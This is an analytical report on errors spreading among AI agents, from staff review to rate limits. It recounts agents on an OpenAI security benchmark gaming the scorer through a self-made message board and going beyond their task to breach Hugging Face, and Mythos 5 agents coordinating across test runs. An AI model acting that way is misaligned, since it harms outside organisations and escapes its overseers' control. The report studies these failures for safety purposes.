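The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, the agent is given a known software fault and must use it to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and some tasks are impossible. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas in a service that supplied software packages to all the agents. Other agents found the request and replied.

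The table combines dates from OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note on an earlier board, asking for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents use the earlier board to help one another | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using it |
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to the board; they let the evaluation continue |
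| 5–7 July | | After an outage, staff rebuild the package service, which erases the board, and resume testing |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | The main new board begins | |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted | |
| 10–11 July | Many more agents join | OpenAI launches new batches of agents |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First confirmed breach of Hugging Face | |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons | |
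| 13 July | The last agents lose their access | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and disables the board |

OpenAI dates the first entry on the new board to 16:01 on 8 July, seven hours before the first message in Wijk and colleagues' account. Both accounts could be right, because the agent that founded the board seems to have spent about that long making test entries before it wrote to anyone.

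By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, one agent posted a way to obtain data from the company's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it, and within hours hundreds had dropped other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

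The agents acted on what they read, which is adoption in the strict sense. Like the payment test, the second agent's test showed that the method worked but not that anyone should use it. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but such doubts very rarely stopped an agent. One did refuse to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

### A mistaken belief about the scoring

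Within hours of the first message, agents on the board could work out the correct flag for any task without solving it. They could have submitted their flags and finished, but they believed that the scorer, the program that marks the answers, would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended fault. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

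The agents believed this because their instructions stated that other approaches would fail, and because they read the published paper on ExploitGym as saying that the scorer would look for those approaches. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget, and asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them with a message describing the scorer as "STRICT_CAUSAL", the board's shorthand for the supposed check. The newcomer accepted this and planned its work around it. It also decided that it didn't need to inspect a piece of source code, because the notes reported that its predecessor had already done so.

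This newcomer became one of the board's main organisers. It sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Wijk and colleagues believe most of the board's activity between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into getting round the supposed check. Some agents gave up their own chance of finishing a task to gather information about the scorer for the others.

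The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. The investigators used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, but the results fit the messages on the board.

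The agents had little chance of discovering the mistake, because each one shut down when it submitted its answer, and the scorer ran only after that. An agent that submitted a flag and passed could not tell the others. The faulty payment retry is hard to catch for a similar reason.

It is less clear how many agents copied the belief. They all had similar instructions and could read the same paper, so many could have reached it independently. The founder's message shows that at least one agent got the belief from another, and the wording on the board suggests that more did. Agents that had seen the flag for their task called themselves "poisoned", meaning that they expected the scorer to disqualify them. They probably would not all have chosen that word if each had started worrying about a check independently.

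Correcting the belief would have had a downside for OpenAI. Agents that knew the truth might have left Hugging Face alone, but they would also have had a working method of cheating, and all the other agents would have learned it from the board.

### Mistakes that the agents corrected

The same agents abandoned other wrong ideas quickly. Their machines sometimes crashed and restarted without warning, and they tried to work out why. An early theory was that the machines were running out of memory, but it lost support after agents reported restarts on machines with plenty of free memory. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others soon pointed out that none came at that time.

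Agents also posted warnings on the board. One agent volunteered to try to force a restart, announced the attempt and then went silent. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the crash was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the experiment. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, one of them posted that a credential had stopped working, so that nobody would waste time on it.

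These corrections came quickly because the agents could see whether a restart happened at the predicted time. Even then, correction was incomplete. A later agent predicted another wave from the interval between the previous two and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but that wave did not arrive on time either.

### What OpenAI noticed and when

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The clearest sign came on 27 June, when a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run need not be stopped. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the board existed or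 why it mattered.

Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages but not their habit of leaving them, and agents set up a new board within three days. OpenAI had trained the main model involved in the attack while agents could use an earlier board, and it later found that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

The next alert in OpenAI's account came on 19 July, almost 11 days after the new board began. Staff started stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. By then, Hugging Face had already shut the agents out and announced the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of agents was responsible, but not which model powered it. Hugging Face ended the agents' access about two days after the first confirmed breach, and OpenAI disabled the board nearly nine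 days after that breach.

That delay gave later agents time to find code and other material left over from the attack. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model recovered this material and used it against OpenAI's own systems. They could adopt the original agents' solutions even if those agents were no longer running.

OpenAI states that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems" if it had been running. This system uses AI to check agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, and OpenAI expanded it to cover such tests after the incident. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but the report includes no test results for the timing and no false alarm rate. Its closest evidence is a preliminary experiment with a different safeguard, a model that reviews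 risky actions before an agent takes them. That model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record OpenAI tested.

Even if the claim is right, an alert helps only if someone acts on it. In June, staff had seen the board and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An alert a little over a day before the breach would have come late on 9 July or early on 10 July, in time to prevent the attack. But it would have been too late to keep the scoring belief from the new organiser, which had received it on the morning of 9 July.

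### Why the head count is not a contagion rate

The board grew from one agent to 1,200, but its early growth did not follow the steady doubling of a spreading infection. It had 53 posters after three hours and 76 after six. If the first 53 had come from steady doubling, the doubling time would have been about 31 minutes, and there would have been about 2,800 posters after six hours. The first burst probably consisted largely of agents that were already running and searching the same service, and it slowed once most of them had found the board.

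Much of the later growth came from OpenAI launching new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, which increased the number that could find the board whether or not agents already on it recruited them. Activity fell sharply on 12 July because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, so the decline is also a poor guide to how quickly agents abandon a bad idea. All 11 agents that the investigators' AI tools had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day.

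The agents on the board were also unusual. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, and that they may then have followed their peers readily because the peers' behaviour helped to justify their own. OpenAI's figures support the first claim. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets, which had longer to search, were also more likely to take part.

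OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so even if the total was only 20,000, no more than 6% of them joined the board. Most of the others may never have seen it, so they can't be counted as having resisted it. The figure of more than 90% for the attack may be too high for agents in general, because it covers only agents that had already chosen to spend hours on the board. To estimate a contagion rate, the investigators would have needed to know how many agents read a method, how many of those acted on it, and how many would have done the same without reading it.

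The agents' shared training makes the last number especially hard to guess. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found how similar such agents can be when they traced the use of personal mailboxes on the board. One agent created a mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent created one, apparently without knowing of the first. The earliest clear case of copying came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at yet another mailbox and decided to adopt the convention. Someone who only counted mailboxes would have mistaken the second for a copy of the first.

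Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits, to examine about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one missed a large amount of data and another reported differences between datasets that did not exist. The investigators caught those errors but expect that others remain. The main counts are probably sound because they rest on messages that could be traced to individual agents. The agents' motives and the details of who influenced whom are less certain.

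They also could not compare the main model's results on the same tests with and without a board, because OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident. The records still show that agents can pass on methods and beliefs for days without human involvement, and that hundreds of agents will act on them under these conditions.

### Other improvised boards

The conditions were unusual but may not be unique. Researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. In September, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 472* that another message board used by OpenAI agents had been discovered. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money briefly mentions a set of boards on a German wiki and dates them to before the Hugging Face attack. This is probably the same case, but a brief mention in a blog is weak evidence for the details.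 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects agents to create such channels more often as they become more capable.

Anthropic's models have done something similar. Anderson writes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw this in its security tests. Agents running Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and they used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. Using another agent's account is a simple form of adoption, and it connected runs that were supposed to be separate.

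These cases make it less likely that the July board was a one-off event at one company. They are weaker evidence about ordinary errors, because the agents were being tested and were often trying to get around an obstacle. A developer's coding agent usually has a task it can complete, and it gets shared solutions from a channel that people set up for that purpose.

### A package that did not exist

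One case from such a channel began with a mistake in a skill file. On 14 January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido, a security software company, registered the name react-codeshift on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Nobody had published a package under that name before, but Eriksen reports in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that 237 GitHub repositories already contained instructions for agents to download and run it.

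The name appears to blend those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen traced it to a single commit on 17 October 2025 that added 47 skill files to a public collection. A language model had written the files, and there was no sign that anyone had reviewed them. At least two contained the faulty command. Eriksen found that all 237 repositories traced back to this one source, although language models often invent plausible package names and could have produced the same one independently.

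Aikido's later account overstates the evidence in saying that the name "spread on its own". Almost all the copies were forks, complete duplicates of a repository that a GitHub user can make with a click. About 100 forks kept the file in its original location, one user copied it into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. Eriksen writes of agents teaching agents but gives no evidence that agents made the copies. People could have made most or all of them, many without opening the file that contained the error.

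Most of the copies also came directly from the original collection rather than from other copies, and they accumulated over 89 days, an average of fewer than three a day. The spread of such an error depends on how popular its source is. Removing the command from the source would probably have slowed the spread, but copies already made would have kept it.

Far fewer deployments seem to have run the command than had a copy of it. After Eriksen registered the name, npm recorded about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to automatic scanners and sites that mirror the registry. He attributes the 12 downloads over the next five days (4, 1, 3, 1 and 3) to agents following the skill, because downloads of other invented packages he had registered fell to zero after the first day. That is a reasonable inference, but download counts do not distinguish agents from people following the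 same instructions. Nobody seems to have independently checked his account, and Aikido has a commercial interest in the danger he describes.

No harm followed, because the package Eriksen published was empty. Ordinary documentation can also contain faulty commands of this kind. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following a database tool's documentation and finding that it, too, named a package that did not exist.

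Before January, an agent that ran the react-codeshift command would have received an error message, which gave it a good reason to look for the correct tool. If an attacker had registered the name first, the same command would have appeared to work while running the attacker's code. The skill files would not have changed, so a developer who had tested one in December and seen a harmless failure would have had no warning. Eriksen's registration protected every copy, including those whose owners did not know about the problem, but it did not correct the instructions in any of them.

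## How quickly can people notice, decide and undo?

Eriksen made every copy of the react-codeshift command harmless by registering one name, but few errors can be stopped so easily. Response time usually includes noticing a problem, diagnosing its cause, deciding what to do and withdrawing the solution. Repairing the damage comes afterwards and can take far longer.

### The stages of a response to the payment retry

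Suppose again that use of the retry doubles every 30 minutes among 10,000 shops, and that each shop charges one customer twice for every 50 hours of use. On average, the first double charge comes about three hours after the first adoption, when roughly 70 shops have the retry. People then have about 15 minutes to complete their whole response before the hundredth shop adopts it. If use doubled every two hours instead, they would have almost five hours.

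Neither is long enough if the first sign of trouble is a customer's complaint. The durations in this table are invented to show how the stages might compare.

| Stage | What has to happen | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A customer sees the second charge and complains to the shop | 2 days from the first adoption |
| Diagnosing | An engineer traces the charge to the retry, and the retry to the shared store | 3 hours |
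| Deciding | The store's operator judges whether to remove an entry that many agents have confirmed | 1 hour |
| Withdrawing | The operator deletes the entry, and each shop removes its own copy | Minutes for the entry, days or weeks for the copies |
| Repairing | Shops identify the affected customers and refund them | Weeks |

By the time of the complaint, all 10,000 shops use the retry. Together they have made about 8,300 double charges and make another 200 every hour. If the complaint had come after one day instead of two, the total would have been about 3,500. Cutting the diagnosis from three hours to one would prevent only 400 of them.

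Diagnosis may also go wrong because each shop sees so little of the problem. One double charge every two days looks like a glitch at the bank. Only someone who sees complaints from many shops, such as the payment provider, is likely to spot a pattern. An engineer who finds the loop may not learn that it came from a shared store of solutions, since the agent may have adapted the code and kept no record of its source. The engineer would then fix one shop and close the case, leaving the fault in the other 9,999.

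The person deciding must weigh one complaint against perhaps hundreds of confirmations about an entry that works well in shops that attach an idempotency key. People can make the wrong decision even after a good diagnosis, as when OpenAI's staff found their agents' message board and let the run continue.

### Why people miss silent faults

Many agents do work that gives no early sign of failure. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put agents into use. One team's insurance agents got feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. Coding agents can get feedback sooner by compiling their code and running tests, but these checks would not catch the payment retry, which passes its test.

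A person who read the code closely might catch the fault before any customer did. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people manage this. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks detected in two, and had a silent fault, which the checks did not detect, in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

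Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded result. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

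One task resembled the payment retry. The agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed this fault 75% of the time, the best result for any task, compared with 8% for the hardest. A single example exposes the refund error, because a charge and an equal refund should leave a balance of zero. Reviewers would probably do worse on the payment retry, because no example run against the shop's simulated provider would expose the error.

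Programming experience seemed to help, though the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall fix rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. People who have learned to expect faults may therefore find more of them.

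That alertness may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. The tasks were also short exercises, and at least one participant considered them low stakes. Professionals responsible for real money might check more carefully.

Running the agent again may not reveal the fault either. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a study of coding agents, GPT-5 submitted a patch in all five runs on 19 of the 50 tasks, and every patch failed. The agent tended to misread the task the same way each time. A reviewer who took the repeated submissions as a good sign would have been wrong on all 19 tasks. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may fail less often.

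The evidence people need to notice an error may already be in the agents' records. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, which left most of the run to catch it. A language model read and classified the runs, so the percentages are uncertain. The study also covered only failed runs, so its figures don't show how often agents correct errors in time.

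### The review queue

People could review every solution before release instead of waiting for complaints, but a backlog will build if agents submit solutions faster than reviewers can check them. Suppose agents submit 600 new solutions a day to a store whose reviewers can check 200. The backlog grows by 400 a day and reaches 2,000 after five days. If the reviewers take the oldest submissions first, a solution that arrives then will wait ten days, and one that arrives five days later will wait 20.

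The operator can hold every solution until someone has reviewed it. Agents will then keep rediscovering fixes already in the queue, and may lengthen it by submitting them again. A correction to an entry already in use would also wait, unless reviewers take corrections first.

Alternatively, the operator can release solutions at once and review them later. A faulty solution can then spread for ten days before anyone reviews it, far longer than the retry takes to reach nearly every shop.

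The operator could also ask reviewers to work faster. Five reviewers working eight hours each have 12 minutes per solution if together they check 200 a day, but only 4 minutes if they check 600. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into correcting the fault, so slower reviews would not necessarily have caught the missed faults. Still, 4 minutes is very little time to think of a test that the agent didn't think of.

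Hiring more reviewers would clear the queue but would not catch every fault. Suppose 30 of the day's 600 solutions have silent faults and reviewers catch 39% of the faulty ones they check, as participants did. Checking 200 solutions at random would catch about 4 of the 30, and checking all 600 would catch about 12. Reviewers would approve the other 18, and that approval might make agents trust those solutions more.

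### What happened to review at one company

A real company faced a similar choice when its developers took up coding agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

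The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84% over the same period.

About half of all pull requests received only a silent approval, in which a person accepts the change and writes nothing. The typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. Reviewers seem to have handled most of the extra work by approving it without comment, though they may still have read the code.

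Delays lengthened much as they would in the invented queue. Before the surge, 90% of the pull requests that received written comments went from first commit to merge within about 63 hours. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests fell in 2026, but He and colleagues found that this was because the company sent fewer of them through detailed human review, where the queue stayed slow.

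None of this led to an obvious increase in faulty code. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to a disproportionate number of bug fixes over the following two weeks. These results count against the fear that errors will surge as soon as people review less. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors, or the changes that people didn't review may have been mostly safe.

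Developers reverse a change only after they notice a fault, so counting reversals would leave out errors that nobody notices. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out problems that their measures don't capture.

Other data suggest that the company was not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed pull requests with traceable AI use less often than other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, and the review rate for the others stayed at about 80%. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. No AI use was traceable in early 2024, so these developers already worked with less review than most before it appeared in the data.

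Reviewers in those organisations also wrote fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted work and to 46% for other work. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review.

When people do discuss AI-written code, they may discuss it more thoroughly. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues likewise found that AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Reviewers may be spending their limited time on changes that look doubtful, which is sensible but would not help them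 catch a fault that looks like good practice.

### How much review would be enough?

Organisations can reduce the risk by giving agents less freedom. Pan and colleagues also surveyed the developers of 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that stops this often has few opportunities to copy a bad solution unobserved. Of the 31 who said how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on human checks. Several of the interviewed teams also kept agents from changing live systems directly. The survey ran from July to October 2025, so agents may now run longer between stops.

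Reviewers could also save time by checking only the work about which an agent is unsure. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, estimated how much review this would require. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system also stated its confidence. In the proposed arrangement, answers below a certain confidence go to a person, and the overall share of correct answers is

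R = qh + (1 − q)s,

where *q* is the share that goes to a person, *h* is the share of those that the person gets right, and *s* is the share of the remaining answers that are right. The researchers assumed that *h* was 0.9 instead of measuring it. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

A person had to review 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers to reach a target of 76% correct, and 39.2% of GPT-5.4's. The two models were almost equally accurate without any review, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. The 70.4% of Sonnet 5's answers that nobody reviewed were right about 84% of the time. Taking reviewed answers as right 90% of the time, about 86% of all answers were right (0.296 × 0.9 + 0.704 × 0.84). That is well above the target because the researchers built in a margin so that the result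 would hold for new cases.

In the store that receives 600 solutions a day, these shares would mean about 180 and 235 reviews a day. A team that can do 200 could keep up with the first system but not the second. With a target of 85%, reviewers had to check more than 90% of every system's answers, which would be over 540 a day in this store. No target above 90% could be met, because the reviewers were right only 90% of the time.

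Medical records differ greatly from software fixes, so the exact shares may not carry over. The method also depends on agents being less confident when they are wrong. An agent that has just seen the payment test pass has good reason to report high confidence even if it is wrong, and its retry would then skip the review.

### Knight Capital

Long before AI agents existed, automated systems were already acting faster than their operators could respond. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to the stock market. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On that server, a signal intended for the new code activated an old function that Knight no longer used. The function kept sending orders without registering that it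 had already filled the customers' requests, and in about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

Knight could have noticed the error before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned it, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once the market opened, staff had to diagnose the fault while the software went on trading. In one attempt to stop it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too.

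A shop could make the same mistake with the payment retry. An engineer under pressure to stop the double charges might undo the shop's most recent update, even though it had added idempotency keys to some payments.

Knight kept losing money after the orders stopped, because it had bought billions of dollars' worth of shares it didn't want and sold billions' worth it didn't own. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of runaway trading.

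### CrowdStrike

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused widespread damage in July 2024, even though the company responded quickly. CrowdStrike's software protects computers against attack and regularly downloads new instructions for recognising threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company sent out a file that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its incident review. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million machines.

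Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet downloaded it. Many that already had it crashed again whenever they started, often before they could fetch the corrected version. Technicians had to start them in a recovery mode and delete the file, in many cases one machine at a time. CrowdStrike's chief executive reported on 25 July that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online, a recovery that took about a hundred times as long as withdrawing the file.

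Neither case involved agents copying from one another. Knight's fault stayed within one firm, and CrowdStrike's came from a single publisher, much as a faulty skill file would reach every deployment that synchronises with the same source. People could see the effects of both faults within minutes. The payment retry would probably spread more slowly than CrowdStrike's file, but people would take much longer to notice it.

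### Repairing the damage

Once the shops have removed the retry, they still have to return customers' money. They must first separate the double charges from genuine repeat purchases, which may mean comparing every order with the payment provider's records. A shop should remove the retry before it starts paying refunds, because a refund request can time out just as a payment can, and code that still resends such requests without a key could refund some customers twice.

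Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not reverse what it has done to other systems. In one run that Wang, Wen and colleagues describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question through the company's chat. Instead, it renamed its account "Alex Turner" and never changed the name back. Reloading the agent's earlier memory would not have changed it back either. The researchers judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 of the failed runs, the error lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

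They also cite evidence that a restored agent can repeat actions it had already completed, including payments. An idempotency key does not always prevent this, because the agent writes its request afresh each time. If the wording changes, a key calculated from the new request may not match the original key, and the provider would then treat the repeat as a new payment. To avoid this, the shop can create the key once, store it with the order where the agent can't alter it, and attach it to every attempt to collect that payment.

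## Can limits on speed and reach buy enough time?

In the payment example, the first complaint arrives after about two days, by which time all 10,000 shops use the retry. An operator could slow the spread, or confine it to fewer shops, so the complaint arrives while the problem is still small. These two limits change different quantities in the timing model, so they fail in different circumstances.

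### Caps on adoption

A *rate limit* caps how many deployments may adopt a new solution in a given time. Suppose every copy of the retry passes through one store, which lets at most five shops an hour adopt any new entry. Use doubles every 30 minutes at first, but within an hour growth reaches the cap and stays at five shops an hour. The hundredth shop adopts the retry after about 20 hours, instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes without the limit.

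The cap also delays evidence of the fault, because fewer shops are using the retry. The first double charge comes after about 4 hours and 40 minutes instead of three hours, and the complaint comes later too. Even so, only about 270 shops have the retry by the time an engineer has traced the fault and the operator has deleted the entry. By then there have been about 140 double charges, compared with about 9,100 without the cap.

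If nobody can count adoptions across all the shops, each deployment could limit its own sharing. If each agent may pass the retry to only one new shop every ten hours, growth stays exponential, but the doubling time rises to about 7 hours, and the hundredth shop adopts the retry after about 46 hours. If shops also drop the retry after an average of five hours, each shop passes it to an average of only 0.5 other shops, and the spread dies out.

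Neither kind of cap removes the error. If nobody responds, five adoptions an hour are enough to reach all 10,000 shops in 12 weeks.

### Waiting periods, expiry dates and separate groups

A waiting period keeps an entry private for a fixed time. It doesn't slow the spread afterwards, so it helps only if someone finds the fault in the meantime, most likely at the shop where the solution began. In the example, that shop double-charges a customer about once every 50 hours, and the customer complains 45 hours later. The chance that the shop has received a complaint is about 6% after two days, 64% after four days and 91% after a week. cq's approval step also holds entries back, but only until a reviewer decides, which may be long before any customer complains.

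An expiry date makes agents stop using a solution after a set time unless someone renews it. If the number of deployments using the retry doubles every 30 minutes, solutions would have to expire within 43 minutes to reverse the spread, which would make the solution store useless. Expiry works better against slow growth. If 30 shops an hour look up the retry and each stops using it after three days, the number using it levels off at about 2,200.

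But if an agent has already written the loop into a shop's checkout, the code stays there after the note expires. An agent that renews its notes by rerunning the original test would also renew the faulty note.

Separate groups limit how many deployments an error can reach. If an operator splits the 10,000 shops into 20 equal groups that don't share solutions, the retry stops at 500 shops. The operator can also compare groups. If shops in one group refund far more duplicate payments than the rest, the solutions that group has been sharing are worth examining. The main drawback is that when one group finds a correct fix, the other 19 have to rediscover it or wait for a person to bring it to them.

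Small leaks between groups can undo the separation. If each shop using the retry has a 1% chance of carrying it into another group, 500 shops will start five more outbreaks on average. In July, OpenAI's agents found such a leak in the package service they shared. Separation also doesn't prevent errors with a common cause, because agents on the same model may write the retry independently in all 20 groups.

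### How large and how long must a trial be?

In a *staged release*, a few deployments use a solution first, and the operator widens its reach only if no fault appears. If a fault shows in a fraction *p* of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that shows in 1% of uses has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 uses and a 95% chance in 300. As a rule of thumb, if a fault shows in a fraction *p* of uses, it takes about 3/*p* uses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

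| Uses in the trial | Chance of seeing a fault that shows in 1% of uses | Chance if it shows in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

A fault that occurs in 0.1% of uses would not show up in a 300-use trial about three times in four. If 10,000 shops then each used the solution ten times a day, the fault would cause 100 failures a day.

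Only uses that could go wrong count towards the total. If two-thirds of the trial's 300 payments carry an idempotency key, only 100 could charge a customer twice, and the chance of seeing a 1% fault falls back to 63%. Payments to a simulated provider don't count.

The trial must also last long enough for faults to become visible. If a fault takes three days to show, a one-day trial would miss it, no matter how many deployments take part. Twenty shops that tried the payment retry for a day would make about ten double charges, but no customer would have complained by then. The operator would see 20 working checkouts and release the retry to everyone.

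For a 95% chance of detecting the fault, a trial in 20 shops needs about 7.5 hours for at least one double charge to occur and another 45 hours for the complaint to arrive. Using 200 shops would shorten the trial by less than seven hours, because the complaint would take just as long, but it would raise the expected number of double charges from about 20 to about 180. When a fault takes a long time to be noticed, a small trial is therefore better than a large one of nearly the same length. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have been much easier to catch, because a trial on a few machines would have exposed it within minutes.

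Some faults appear only at scale. Twenty shops resending their payments won't overload a provider, but 2,000 might. An operator could catch such a fault by widening the release in steps, from 20 shops to 200 and then 2,000, and waiting at each step. If each step lasted about two days, a correct fix would take nearly a week to reach every shop.

### Williamson's throttle

Rate limits performed well in tests against computer worms. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed limiting how often a computer could connect to machines it had not recently contacted. A worm tries to reach as many different machines as quickly as it can, whereas ordinary users make fewer connections and often return to the same machines. The limit makes it harder for an infected computer to infect others, but it doesn't protect a computer from being infected.

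Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe software that limits how quickly a computer can contact new machines. The software keeps a list of up to five machines the computer has recently contacted and lets requests to those machines through immediately. A request to any other machine goes through if the list has a free place, and otherwise joins a queue. Once a second, the software releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same machine, and adds that machine to the list in place of the oldest. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the software blocks all further connections.

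The throttle barely slows normal use, because people seldom contact more than one new machine a second. Among the users that Twycross and Williamson observed, the queue rarely held more than a handful of requests. When the throttle delays a legitimate request, the user usually waits about a second and doesn't lose the connection. Several researchers ran the throttle on their own machines without reporting any slowdown. Twycross and Williamson also replayed recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network, and the throttle let most of it through without delay and flagged none of it as a worm. They describe these results as preliminary.

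A fast worm fills the queue quickly. The throttle blocked Nimda, a real worm, after a quarter of a second, when it had made only one connection. A harmless test worm that tried 20 machines a second made five connections before the throttle stopped it at 5.4 seconds. Slower worms get further. Because the throttle releases one request each second, a worm that tried two new machines a second would add only one request a second to the queue, and would make about 100 connections before it was blocked. A worm that tried only one a second would never fill the queue.

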